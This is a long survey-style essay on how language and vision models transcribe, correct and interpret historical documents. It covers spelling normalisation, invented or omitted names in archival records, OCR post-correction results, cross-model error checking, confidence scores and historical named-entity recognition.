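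For each of 15 systems, they then counted how many of the errors on shuffled English words were restorations of the original word. Restorations made up 59% of these errors for olmOCR 2, 27% for Qwen3.5-4B and 24% for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini 3 Flash and the conventional programs Tesseract and docTR restored none. Most systems copied most of the shuffled words correctly, so restorations were a much smaller share of all the words than of the errors. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, got only 3% of the words wrong and restored fewer than one in a hundred.

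Short words were most at risk of being corrected. When Lee and colleagues asked another small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to read single highlighted words, it restored the original spelling of 8–10% of shuffled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. It never restored a word whose letters they had replaced at random, since nothing remained to suggest the original. Internally, the model gave more weight to the altered part of the image than to the same spot on an unaltered page, so it had not simply overlooked the change. Old spellings such as "imploy" are short and differ from the modern form by one letter, so they should also be prone to this error, but this is an inference because the test used neither old spellings nor damaged pages.

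Lee and colleagues argue that systems with stronger expectations about language rewrite more. Gemini 3 Flash does not fit this well, since it very probably has stronger expectations than a model with four billion parameters, yet it restored nothing. Bayes' rule may explain this, because clear evidence outweighs even a strong expectation if a model reads the image well enough. Models with strong expectations should then rewrite more when the page is faint.

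The effect is larger in other scripts. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared five open VLMs with two conventional recognisers on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. They also tested the systems on clean images of text with the characters rearranged. At the strongest setting, the VLMs' median CER rose by 13 to 42 percentage points in Greek and by 11 to 26 in Arabic, while the conventional recognisers' CER rose by no more than about 6 points in either language. Rearranging whole words had little effect on any system, so the VLMs seem to depend more on familiar spelling than on familiar sentences. Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge that the VLMs may just find strange letter sequences hard to read.

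They tried to separate guessing from misreading by running three of the VLMs with and without the image. If a wrong word is almost as probable without the image, the model was probably guessing. In Greek, olmOCR 2's substitutions of one real word for another depended less on the image than its confusions of similar letters did. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the word substitutions depended more on the image than the letter confusions did. The same mistake in a transcript may therefore be a guess by one model and a misreading by another, and only a guess neatly fits the example of "Smyth" and "Smith".

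### Modernised spellings and misplaced old letters

A model trained on historical text can still normalise spelling. Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026), in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen VLM and TrOCR, a smaller model built to recognise text, on the same 195,000 lines, most of them from 18th-century books. The transcripts kept the original spelling. On about 10,000 lines from other books, Qwen had a character error rate of 0.60% and TrOCR 1.05%. But Qwen still changed "Antient history" to "Ancient history" and "imploy" to "employ". TrOCR's normalisation was mostly limited to splitting joined letters, as in "Caesar" for "Cæsar", and its other mistakes produced strings that are not words more often than Qwen's did.

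Vesalainen and colleagues conclude that the VLM's much lower error rate may outweigh the risk of silent changes, even for scholarly editions. This is reasonable for an edition whose editors will check every line against the image, but less reassuring for a collection that nobody will proofread. The contrast between the models also rests mainly on examples, because the overall share of errors that formed real words did not clearly differ between them.

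Gemini 3 Pro shows the same tendency on English handwriting. In the tests for Generative History, 61% of its errors replaced what was on the page with something statistically more probable, usually standard spelling, capitals or punctuation. Humphries and Leddy stress that it avoided such substitutions about 99% of the time. The follow-up compared its transcripts with those of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and found 33 identical errors shared by all three. About a third were modernised spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss". Models from two companies made the same corrections, which suggests that they learned similar patterns from similar text.

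Normalisation does more harm because it is inconsistent. On a typewritten Uruguayan document, Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish for "bees", but left the misspelling "permamentes" alone. No rule can reverse changes like these, because the transcript does not show which standard spellings came from the typist and which from the model.

Models can also insert letters that are older than the text they are transcribing. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, tested 12 models on 1,029 pages from Russian books printed between 1752 and 1801. The books use the Civil font, which Peter the Great introduced in 1708–1710 and which dropped several letters of the older Church Slavonic alphabet. OpenAI's GPT-4o inserted at least one such letter in 59% of files. It often replaced я with its medieval predecessor, the little yus (ѧ), in words such as "десяти"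 ("ten").

The same models modernised other letters. *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, a companion paper by Levchenko, tracks the letter ї, which printers gradually gave up during the century. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept it in 30% of cases, and two others kept it in 2%. Most of the time the models wrote і, with one dot instead of two. Much of this is not visible in the overall CER. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a CER of 3.4% on these books but got 9.8% of the period's distinctive letters wrong, and for Gemini 2.0 the figures were 6.1% and 32.0%.

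Levchenko's explanation is that the models learned from Russian text of many periods without reliable dates, so they treat unusual letters as a sign of age in general. If a model treats a page as old, medieval letters become more probable, and a smudge or worn piece of type may be enough to produce one. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed, since Levchenko's basic version called for preserving "the original Old Russian orthography", and "Old Russian" is also a name for the medieval language. A longer Russian prompt that ruled out the Church Slavonic letters reduced several models' overall error rates, but Levchenko does not report how much it reduced the archaic insertions.

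Later models improved unevenly. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, still inserted four kinds of archaic letter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash inserted some too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 inserted very few, though the companion paper shows the newer Claude Sonnet 4 inserting one in a verb ending. Levchenko gives a percentage of files only for GPT-4o and tested no models from 2026, so the rate for current models is unknown.

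### Changed and added names in a dictatorship's files

A substitution can change a document's meaning without disturbing its grammar. Vesalainen and colleagues' Qwen model turned "rigorously enforced" into "merely enforced", which nearly reverses the sense. It also turned "Groans of the Britains" into "Gentleman of the Britains". In files about political repression, similar errors affect people's names.

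Gardella et al. studied the Berrutti Archive, a microfilm collection of more than three million pages, produced mainly during Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. Human rights investigators use it to identify victims and reconstruct what the state did. The documents are mostly typewritten, with some handwritten notes, and every pixel in the scans is either black or white. The authorities released 175 page images for research. Gardella et al. tested only models that can run on local computers, because the archive as a whole is too sensitive to send to a commercial service.

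| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | General VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Qwen 3.6 | General VLM | 2.01% | 9.19% |
| Gemma 4 | General VLM | 3.27% | 10.06% |
| Surya-OCR | Specialised VLM | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR | Conventional OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract | Conventional OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% |

Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had less than a third of DocTR's median character error rate (CER), but its mean CER was slightly higher. The gap between Qwen's median and mean implies that it did very badly on a few pages. If nine pages in ten had a CER of 1.72%, the tenth would need a CER of about 96% to bring the mean to 11.17%. Gardella et al. found that models skipped large blocks of text on some pages and on others fell into endless repetition, often after a long row of dots. Failures like these raise the CER sharply, and anyone who opens the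 transcript can see the repetition.

Plausible errors barely affect either figure. In lists of names, several VLMs added people who were not on the page, even where the typing was clear. Adding "Juan Pérez" on a new line to a page of 2,000 characters raises the CER by about 0.55 percentage points, so a transcription could include a non-existent suspect or victim and still score well. Models also replaced some people's names and countries with others. Most of these substitutions occurred where the text was clearly legible, so the microfilm is unlikely to explain them.

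Gardella et al. compared models on one of several passages so damaged that no text survived. Although prompted not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable, most of the models wrote plausible words. Different models wrote different words, which is good evidence that the words did not come from the image. When a reading was doubtful, Surya tended to output English words, although the documents are in Spanish.

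Gardella et al. give examples of these errors but do not count them, so their study shows that the errors happen in several current models, but not how many added names a reader should expect per hundred pages. DocTR is not a simple alternative because, although it did not correct the typists' spelling, it misread enough letters that it often failed to preserve the original spelling.

In another project, a model did often mark its readings as uncertain when instructed to. *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers* (2026) describes the machine transcription of 51,008 scans of manuscripts by Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of space flight. The instructions required a question mark in brackets after any uncertain reading and a separate mark for unreadable passages. The transcripts contain 299,939 uncertainty marks, or about six per scan. Nobody has checked the transcripts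 by hand against the scans, so the marks may not fall on the words that are wrong.

### Missing lines in the Havana prison registers

Omissions are harder to catch than invented names because they leave nothing in the transcript for a suspicious reader to look up. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes a year of reading 19th-century registers from the royal prison of Havana with an AI model. The 12 volumes record the age, legal condition, alleged offence and fate of thousands of people. The model read the handwriting quickly and mostly accurately. Its typical error was to leave something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the brief line that recorded a prisoner's death.

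If the line about the prisoner's death has 30 characters and the page has 3,000, leaving it out raises the character error rate (CER) by one percentage point. The entry still reads as a complete record, and the prisoner seems to have survived. Checking each transcribed word against the page won't reveal the omission, because every word in the transcript is correct. To find it, the checker has to look for each word on the page in the transcript.

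Sanjurjo adds that an invented detail "announces itself to anyone who checks". That is true for a historian who compares each entry with the image, as the Havana project does, but not for someone who searches a finished database of Uruguayan names. Sanjurjo, one of the project's leaders, is also reporting an observation rather than a count of errors, so the account cannot show how much more common omissions were than inventions.

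The Tsiolkovsky catalogue publishes only files that the model has transcribed in full, because a partial transcript can read as a complete text even though the middle is missing. The catalogue describes this as the worst kind of error an archival edition can contain. *ATHAAR* (2026) found that models fine-tuned for handwriting recognition struggled to transcribe lines from medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts without inventing or dropping words. Gemini 3 Flash did better overall but had trouble with joined and stretched letters.

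### Why the English tests found no hallucinations

Humphries and Leddy report that hallucinations were "entirely absent" from Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts of about 10,000 words of English handwriting. The follow-up also found no hallucinations, and no errors that would change a text's meaning. It concludes that models no longer invent whole sentences and paragraphs, as they did a couple of years earlier, or at least not more often than once in 10,000 words.

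Part of the disagreement with the Uruguayan study comes from definitions. Humphries and Leddy count an insertion or replacement as a hallucination only if it does not derive from the text. They classed 20 other wrong words, such as "those" for "these" and "in" for "on", as spelling errors. Someone reading only the transcript could not notice most of them. The three-model comparison also found five small deletions and two small insertions among the 33 shared errors. Gemini's transcripts therefore had a few errors that read as correct text.

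The sample is also too small to rule out rare invented passages. If one document in fifty contained one, a random set of 50 documents would include none of them 36% of the time. Running each document through Gemini ten times adds little, because the transcripts were almost identical. In an archive with a million pages, a rate of one document in fifty would mean a large number of invented passages.

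Even so, a model that added names as readily as some of those in the Uruguayan study would probably have been caught. Language is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, since Spanish is plentiful on the web. Typewriting is also normally easier to read than 18th-century handwriting. Language probably matters more for the Russian books, because modern editions and databases usually replace the old spelling, leaving models few examples of it.

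Image quality is a better explanation for the words that models invented in unreadable passages. Humphries and Leddy's documents varied in resolution but were mostly legible, while the Uruguayan microfilm had lost whole areas of text. Where the image carries no information, the model's transcription depends only on its prior expectations. But poor images cannot explain the names that models changed on clearly legible pages. HKUST Library's *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* similarly found that poor vision alone rarely accounted for high error rates on Chinese newspapers from the 1940s.

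The remaining possible explanations are the model and the kind of document. In Lee and colleagues' tests, models differed widely on identical pages. Gemini 3 Flash restored no shuffled words, while several small open models restored many. Lists of names may also be harder than letters and minutes, because the surrounding words do little to help predict the next name and a plausible extra name could fit anywhere in the list. In Humphries and Leddy's tests, names and numbers made up 6% of Gemini's errors.

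The model is probably the largest factor in the name errors, but no study has changed the model, the images and the type of document one at a time. Researchers could start by running a current Gemini model on the 175 Uruguayan pages that are already public, which would not expose the rest of the archive. If it still added names to the lists, Humphries and Leddy's result would be due more to their documents than to the model.

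## Correcting and checking machine transcripts

There are two ways to deal with errors in a machine transcript. In post-correction, a second model rewrites the transcript. This takes almost no labour, so a library can apply it to millions of pages, but nobody reviews the changes. In checking, software marks the places most likely to be wrong, and a person compares them with the page image and decides what to change. This only works if the software marks the words that are wrong.

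### The HIPE-OCRepair competition

Many libraries ran OCR on their newspapers years ago and cannot afford to process the scans again, so they want to repair the text they have. In 2024, Boros, Ehrmann and other researchers tested fourteen language models on this task and found that the models usually made historical transcripts worse. The researchers called such correction "a rather distant and even dangerous prospect", as quoted in *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (Greif, Griesshaber and Greif, 2025).

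Two years later the results were much better. In *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026) report on four teams' attempts to correct the OCR text of newspapers and books in English, French and German from the 17th to the 20th century. Each system received the OCR text of a passage, typically a paragraph or a page, along with its language and sometimes its date and title, but not the image. Each system had to restore the original words without modernising them or adding anything. The organisers left out documents with a character error rate (CER) above 15%, so the results do not cover the worst OCR.

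The main score was the character match error rate (cMER):

cMER = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)

H is the number of characters that match the ground truth, and the other letters have the same meaning as in CER. Because insertions also count in the denominator, cMER cannot exceed 100%. The looping transcript with a CER of 209% would have a cMER of 68%. A second measure, the preference score, is the average over all passages, where each passage counts as +1 if correction lowered its error rate, −1 if correction raised it and 0 if it did not change. The scoring ignored capitals and punctuation, and the ground truth did not keep old letterforms such as the long s. A good score therefore means that the text is easier to search, but it may not satisfy an editor.

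| System | German cMER | English cMER | French cMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.86% | 2.15% | 1.76% |
| BnF-Mistral, best run | 0.61% | 0.46% | 0.42% |
| BLOCR | 1.53% | 0.70% | 0.96% |
| L3i | 2.02% | 1.80% | 1.45% |
| Zakaria-ENSIAS | – | 1.76% | 1.85% |

The winning team, from the National Library of France and Mistral AI, removed 76% to 79% of the errors in every language. Its lower scores in French and English therefore mostly reflect better OCR to begin with. BLOCR, from the British Library, removed 67% of the errors in English but only about 46% in German and French. It used DeepSeek for English and Gemma 3 for the other two, so the gap may come from the models rather than the languages.

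The winners had adapted their model far more than anyone else. They trained a 24-billion-parameter model further on about 80 billion tokens, mostly from the library's pre-1900 documents, and then fine-tuned it on pairs of faulty and correct text. When the system corrected a passage, an automatic judge checked for invented or missing text and could trigger up to three retries.

Zakaria-ENSIAS, which used a small model without any training, had a preference score of 0.60 in French, so it improved many more passages than it harmed. But it raised the overall error rate because the damage to a minority of passages outweighed the gains on the rest.

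### Why good transcripts get worse

Suppose that a share e of a transcript's characters are wrong. A corrector repairs a share r of these errors and spoils a share d of the correct characters. The new error rate is:

e′ = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)d

Correction improves a transcript only if the share of characters that are wrong, e, is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of errors the corrector repairs and d is the share of correct characters it spoils. For example, a corrector that repairs 40% of errors and spoils 1% of correct characters helps only when the error rate is above 2.4%. It lowers an error rate from 5.5% to 4.2%, but raises one from 0.4% to 1.2%, because a nearly clean page has few errors to repair and thousands of correct characters to spoil.

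The competition's German books can be used to test this because the organisers digitally degraded some of the page images before running OCR, producing three levels of noise from the same collection. Fonseca Cacho (2026), in *Rewrite, Then Veto*, later ran general models on the same test pages without further training.

| System | Nearly clean | Moderate noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.40% | 2.40% | 5.46% |
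| Best competition run | 0.29% | 0.54% | 0.82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.19% | 1.87% | 4.25% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.27% | 2.08% | 4.33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B with edit filter | 0.33% | 0.95% | 2.35% |

The results for Qwen2.5-72B are close to those in the example. Qwen3-32B made 29 of the 30 nearly clean pages worse and did not change the error rate on the other. Even the best competition runs removed only about a quarter of the errors on nearly clean pages, compared with 85% on the noisiest. The pattern is clear, although each level has only 30 pages and artificial damage is an imperfect substitute for real wear.

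The errors in a good transcript are also harder to repair. A corrector that sees only the text can detect the error in "Srnyth", but not in "Smith" where the page has "Smyth". It also can't distinguish a writer's own spelling, such as "musick", from a recognition error. As the OCR improves, r therefore tends to fall, which raises the break-even point.

Fonseca Cacho tried to reduce d with the edit filter in the table. The filter compares the rewritten text with the original OCR, splits the differences into separate edits, and uses a small trained model to accept or reject each one. It lowered the overall error rate of all five models in the main test. However, it raised the competition winner's error rate from 0.50% to 0.65%, because most of that system's edits were correct, including most of those the filter rejected.

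### When correction did more harm than good

A weak corrector can damage poor transcripts as well as good ones. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen ways of extracting text from modern Spanish scholarship on the Visigothic kingdom. In five of them, Qwen3-8B corrected the extracted text one paragraph at a time. Each of the five did worse on average than the same method without correction.

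| Extraction method | CER before correction | CER after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 1.3% | 17.2% |
| Docling with Tesseract | 10.9% | 21.2% |
| Docling with EasyOCR | 14.6% | 25.4% |
| PyMuPDF | 16.0% | 44.1% |
| Docling without OCR | 16.6% | 22.9% |

The model changed the Latin "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores", although both mean "owners" and the Latin was correct. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it described the model as an expert in Spanish and told it to fix misspelled words. But a few translated words cannot explain the rise in character error rate (CER) from 1.3% to 17.2%. Gómez Rey and colleagues also saw the model invent errors and add explanations despite being told to return only the corrected text. These faults probably contributed more to the increase, though the researchers did not measure how much each fault contributed.

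Stronger correctors can improve transcripts that weaker ones make worse. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on the output of five OCR programs, using 94 passages from Swiss newspapers. GPT-4o cut the character error rate (CER) of EasyOCR, the least accurate program, from 10.9% to 5.1%, but raised that of Google Document AI, the most accurate, from 2.9% to 3.0%. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro improved the output of all five programs and cut Google's CER to 1.75%. A stronger corrector lowers the error rate at which correction stops helping, but does not remove that limit.

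### Correcting with the page image

Giving a model that corrects transcripts the page image as well should help it distinguish old spellings from recognition errors. Greif and colleagues tested this on 30 pages of German-language city directories from the 18th and 19th centuries. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash each image together with a transcript from Transkribus. The average character error rate, ignoring capitals and punctuation, fell from 3.67% to 0.84%.

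Much of that gain came from three directories whose images showed part of a neighbouring page. Transkribus transcribed the stray text, and Gemini removed it. This helped cut the CER on the Lübeck directory of 1870 from 9.81% to 0.45%. On the Riga directory of 1810, correction raised an already low CER from 1.68% to 1.98%. Without the Transkribus transcript, Gemini still averaged a CER of 1.27%. When capitals and punctuation counted, the transcript made even less difference, as Gemini's CER was 1.91% with it and 2.08% without it.

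The advantage seems to disappear when both models are strong. In *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, Humphries reports that correction with the image worked well for English handwriting with earlier models such as Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, but that the newest models add about as many errors as they fix. This is consistent with the Swiss results, where a strong language model corrected conventional OCR. A corrector has to be clearly better than the system that produced the transcript, and few models are clearly better than the current leaders.

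### Using disagreement to find errors

Humphries therefore stopped asking models to correct one another and used their disagreements to show a human reader where to check. If two models transcribe a word differently, at least one is wrong. The experiment started with Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts of the English test documents. These transcripts had 139 errors in 10,060 words, not counting errors in capitalization and punctuation. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed the same images, and software flagged every place where either differed from Gemini 3 Pro.

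Of the 374 differences, 106 marked real errors, which made up 76% of all Gemini 3 Pro's errors. The other 268 were false alarms, where Gemini 3 Pro was right. To check all the differences, a reader had to look at only about 4% of the text. A reader who checked 374 words at random would expect to find only about five errors.

| Measure | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, without capitals and punctuation | 139 | 33 |
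| Modified WER | 1.33% | 0.33% |
| Modified CER | 0.69% | 0.23% |
| Strict WER | 4.42% | 3.53% |
| Strict CER | 1.67% | 1.25% |

The strict word error rate (WER) fell by only a fifth, because most of the errors it counts are in capitals and punctuation. An editor who needs capitals and punctuation exactly as written still has to read the whole text. The figures also hold only if the reader resolves every flag correctly, which is hard for someone new to old handwriting.

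The test produced about seven flags per page. At five seconds per flag, checking a million pages would take roughly 10,000 hours, so a large archive might check only its most important records.

### When models make the same mistake

Comparing models cannot reveal an error that they all make. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, sets out the usual argument for trusting agreement. If one model gets a share ε₁ of fields (such as names or addresses) wrong and another gets ε₂ wrong, and their errors are independent, then:

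P(both wrong) = ε₁ · ε₂

Two models are less likely to agree on the same wrong answer than to both be wrong. For two models reading a French medical directory from 1887, Yi multiplies error rates of 8.7% and 4.4% to get an upper limit of about 0.4%, or one field in 250, for how often they agree on a wrong answer. But these are error rates for words, and a field such as an address contains several words, so the true limit is probably higher.

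In the English handwriting results, the models' errors were far from independent. Gemini 3 Pro made 139 mistakes. If the two checking models each got as many as 5% of the words wrong, and all three models' errors were independent, the expected number of places where all three were wrong would be 139 × 0.05², or about 0.3. In fact, all three gave the same wrong reading in 33 places.

About a third of these errors were the modernised spellings mentioned earlier, such as "Moose" for "Mooss". Humphries attributes them to the original spellings being very improbable given the models' training data. Another third involved page numbers and damaged words, where the models often differed from the ground truth only in how they marked the damage. Three were misread dates or numbers. Models share errors because they learn from similar text and because the same words are hard for all of them. *Auditing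 VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 64–74% of the time, against 26–27% by chance.

Comparing transcripts from different models is good at catching errors that only one model makes, but poor at catching silent modernisation. It should expose many invented passages. In the Uruguayan archive, for example, different models wrote different words for the same unreadable text, so a comparison would have flagged the passage.

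A checker that works differently from the transcribing model should share fewer of its errors, but it may also be less accurate. A checker that misreads one word in ten would produce about 1,000 false alarms in the English documents. Yi considered pairing a language model with conventional OCR, but found in pilot tests that the OCR was too noisy for a useful comparison. Yi instead paired models from different companies and sent their disagreements to a person. A second pair of models and another person repeated the process, and a final reviewer settled any differences between the two versions. On a test page with 76 entries and about 380 fields, this lowered the WER to 0.3%. One of the people had accidentally left a whole entry blank, and the final reviewer would not have noticed without the second version.

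Showing a reader two conflicting versions may also discourage them from accepting a model's reading unchecked, because they have to look at the page to choose between the two. Yi cites research in which people tended to defer to a label that a model had suggested. Yi also recommends having a person check a random sample of the fields on which the models agree, which is the only way to find out how many errors the models share.

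### Confidence scores

A confidence score needs only one model. As a language model writes each token, it calculates a probability for it, and software can combine these into a score for the line. Duan and Guo (2026), in *HistoRAG*, do this for scanned books of local history, using the geometric mean of the probabilities:

c = exp[(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the line and p(tᵢ) is the probability of the i-th token. If nine tokens have a probability of 99% and one has 30%, the line scores 0.88. If a passage has 99 tokens at 99% and one at 30%, it scores 0.98, which barely reflects the doubtful token. Using the lowest token probability as the score does not solve this, because nearly every long passage contains at least one improbable token. Scores are therefore more useful for lines or words than for pages.

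Duan and Guo use the scores to decide whether a rare name is a misreading of a common one. Their system merges two similar names only if every line with the rare form scores below 0.9 and the common form occurs at least five times as often. One clearly read "Smyth" would therefore be enough to keep that name separate from "Smith".

It is less certain how well such scores find errors. Fonseca Cacho tested whether token probabilities could separate a corrector's helpful edits from its harmful ones. When a helpful edit was paired with a harmful one, the helpful edit scored higher only 62–63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained edit filter ranked such pairs correctly about 95% of the time, and did almost as well without the probabilities. The edits were made without the page image, so scores from a model that can see the page may be more informative.

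Even an accurate score would miss some of the errors that matter most to historians. In the earlier example of a name in faint ink, the model gave "Smith" a probability of 0.94. A system that flagged only readings below Duan and Guo's threshold of 0.9 would therefore pass every "Smyth" that the model had turned into "Smith".

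## How language models interpret and imitate the language of the past

Suppose a letter from 1790 calls a sermon "awful", meaning that it filled the listeners with awe. Even with a perfect transcript, a model that gives the word its present meaning will describe the sermon as bad.

Language models can produce anachronisms, attributing to one period a word, object, idea or meaning that belongs to another. They also overlook old names or link them to the wrong person or place. When a user asks for a text in the voice of a past writer, a model may supply ideas or phrases that the writer could not have used. Reading errors are easier to measure than writing errors because a name in a document usually refers to one person, while a past writer could have answered a question in many ways.

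### Old words and new meanings

Researchers use language models to detect when words changed their meaning. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) describes a common method. The software collects every occurrence of a word from dated texts, and a model turns each one into an embedding that reflects the surrounding sentence. If v₁ and v₂ are the word's average embeddings in two periods, the cosine distance between them measures the change:

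d = 1 − cos(v₁, v₂)

Another measure, Shannon entropy, shows how evenly a word's uses are spread across its senses:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of uses that have sense k. Suppose that in 1820 "train" refers to a retinue in 90% of its uses and to a line of wagons in 10%, and that by 1880 these shares have swapped. The entropy is 0.47 bits in both years, so it doesn't show the change, but the cosine distance should. Entropy is more useful when a word gains a new sense without losing the old one.

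These methods can show that usage changed between two periods, but not whether a chatbot will choose the right sense of a word in a particular letter. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) warns that a single model covering several periods may blur the differences between them. Training a separate model for each period avoids this but makes the embeddings hard to compare. *The dynamics of meaning through time* (2025) found that large language models varied widely in how well they tracked changes in meaning, and that the quality of their training data and fine-tuning for the subject mattered more than their size.

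In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to reconstruct 30 entries from the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*, which groups English words under headings. Only 32% of the nouns the model listed appeared under the same heading in the 1911 book, as did 20% of the verbs and 10% of the adverbs. Under "Greatness", the thesaurus refers readers to headings such as Infinity, Multitude and Completeness. The model gave Power, Influence, Eminence and Excellence. The 1911 links are mainly about quantity, whereas the model's are mainly about qualities of people.

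This is weak evidence of anachronism because the scoring counted only exact matches, so a good period synonym could count as an error. Boudourides lists changes in vocabulary only as a possible contributor. Asking the same model to reconstruct a current thesaurus would show how much of the mismatch comes from the book's age.

Models do better when they see the word in a sentence. In *Inspicio*, Ciletti (2026) tested a program that finds the meaning of Latin and Ancient Greek words without a dictionary of either language. A language model translates the sentence into English twice, once literally and once naturally, then gives up to three definitions of the word and up to five English equivalents. The program uses the definitions and equivalents to search WordNet, a database of English word senses. On 150 uses of verbs of perception, the best combination of models put the correct sense among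 its top 50 candidates 96% of the time. The test requires attention to context, since the Latin "video" can mean "I see" or "I understand".

A list of 50 candidates is still far from a single correct reading. Ciletti also chose verbs of perception partly because English has good equivalents for them, whereas a word such as "consul" has no fitting entry in the database. The test therefore leaves out words for vanished offices and customs, which are probably the ones models are most likely to modernise. Insults are also poorly tested. *HALTT* (2026) points out that the standard tests of meaning change rely on general text such as old newspapers and don't label abusive senses, so they rarely show whether a model can identify when a word became an insult or stopped being one.

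### Names of people and places

Named-entity recognition (NER) finds the names in a text and sorts them into types such as person, place and organisation. Entity linking then connects each name to an entry in a database. In an example from Active History's *Can You Read Two Million Pages?* (2026), "Barbadoes" in one collection and "Barbados" in another are linked to the same island.

The HIPE evaluations, whose name stands for "Identifying Historical People, Places and other Entities", tested both tasks in 2020 and 2022. The 2022 data consist of six collections in five languages from the 18th to the 20th century, mainly newspapers and scholarly commentaries. The usual score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the system's names that are correct) and recall R (the share of the correct names that it found):

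F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Zhang and Colavizza ran DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, on the 2022 data in *Named Entity Recognition of Historical Text via Large Language Models* (2025). The table compares its best results on some of the test sets with the best published results from systems trained on labelled examples. The scoring is strict, so a name counts only if the system gets both its type and its exact boundaries right.

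| Collection | DeepSeek-V3, prompted | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|
| German classical commentaries | 72.8% | 93.4% |
| French newspapers (HIPE-2020) | 59.5% | 80.8% |
| German newspapers (HIPE-2020) | 57.9% | 79.4% |
| English newspapers (HIPE-2020) | 56.1% | 63.0% |
| Finnish newspapers (NewsEye) | 51.6% | 64.4% |
| German newspapers (NewsEye) | 32.6% | 47.7% |

Much of the gap probably reflects labelling rules rather than limited knowledge of the past. In a separate comparison of prompts, DeepSeek-V3 scored 24% on the German commentaries with no examples and 67% after seeing one labelled document chosen at random. One document can show a model what counts as a name in this collection, but it contains very little information about 19th-century people. Three or five examples generally worked no better than one. The prompt also told the model that every passage contains names and that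 it must never return an empty list, which encourages it to label things that aren't names.

Specialised systems kept their lead in 2026. In *Stop Choosing Tools. Start Building Them* (Active History, 2026), the historian Jacob Polay reports on fifteen systems that he ran on 100 pages of early modern text. The popular free tool spaCy scored 20%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%, and a four-billion-parameter model that Polay had fine-tuned on a home computer scored 82%. Gemini produced more than 450 false entries, and a typical error among the systems was to label the "East-India Company" as a place, "East India". Polay chose the categories and curated the training examples, so his model had an advantage in learning what he wanted it to label. *ENEIDE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for historical Italian, where a small fine-tuned model reached F1 scores of 78% and 88% on two collections,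 while general models with seven or eight billion parameters scored only moderately when given no examples.

Polay also found that systems tended to miss names that rarely appear. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) describes the same weakness in an earlier test on historical music periodicals, where GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B got more than half of the names right but did poorly on people and places seldom mentioned on the web. *Beyond Single-Negative Preference* (2026) found that, without fine-tuning, a model linking names to database entries often struggled with old spellings, duplicate entries and small geographical differences. Fine-tuning substantially reduced these errors.

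Better spelling rules cannot settle every case, because two people may share a name. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked five models whether pairs of names from the Mongol world referred to the same person. A single ruler from that world may appear in several scripts, under forms that hardly resemble each other. But in five of the pairs, the names were identical and the people were different, as with two women called Oghul Qaimish. Given only the names, the models got none of the 25 answers right. When Chen and Zhang added what each source recorded about the person, such as dates and relatives, the models got 24 right and declined to answer the other.

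No reader could have separated the identical names without that information, so the models' mistake was not reporting that the evidence was insufficient. Including the names could even cause errors. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correctly separated ten pairs of people when it was given only the descriptions, but merged them when it was also given the names. In a database of prisoners or emigrants, the same mistake would combine two people's records.

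### From names to events

The 2026 round of HIPE moved on to what a text implies about the people in it (Opitz, Ehrmann and colleagues, *Overview of HIPE-2026*, 2026). It gave 17 teams historical documents with pairs of people and places. For each pair, a system had to decide whether the person had certainly been at the place before publication, had probably been there, or had not. For newspapers, it also had to decide whether the person was there around the time of publication. The score averages the recall for each possible answer, so rare answers count as much as common ones. Random guessing would score about 42% on the newspapers.

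The best system scored 74.8% across German, English and French newspapers, while a simple baseline with three billion parameters scored 58.2%. The winning team prompted a large open model without fine-tuning it, and the runner-up, at 70.0%, prompted GPT-5.5. Large general models led on this task, which depends on inference, although specialised systems were better at labelling names. The organisers provided only about 35 human-labelled articles per language for training, which limited what specialised systems could learn.

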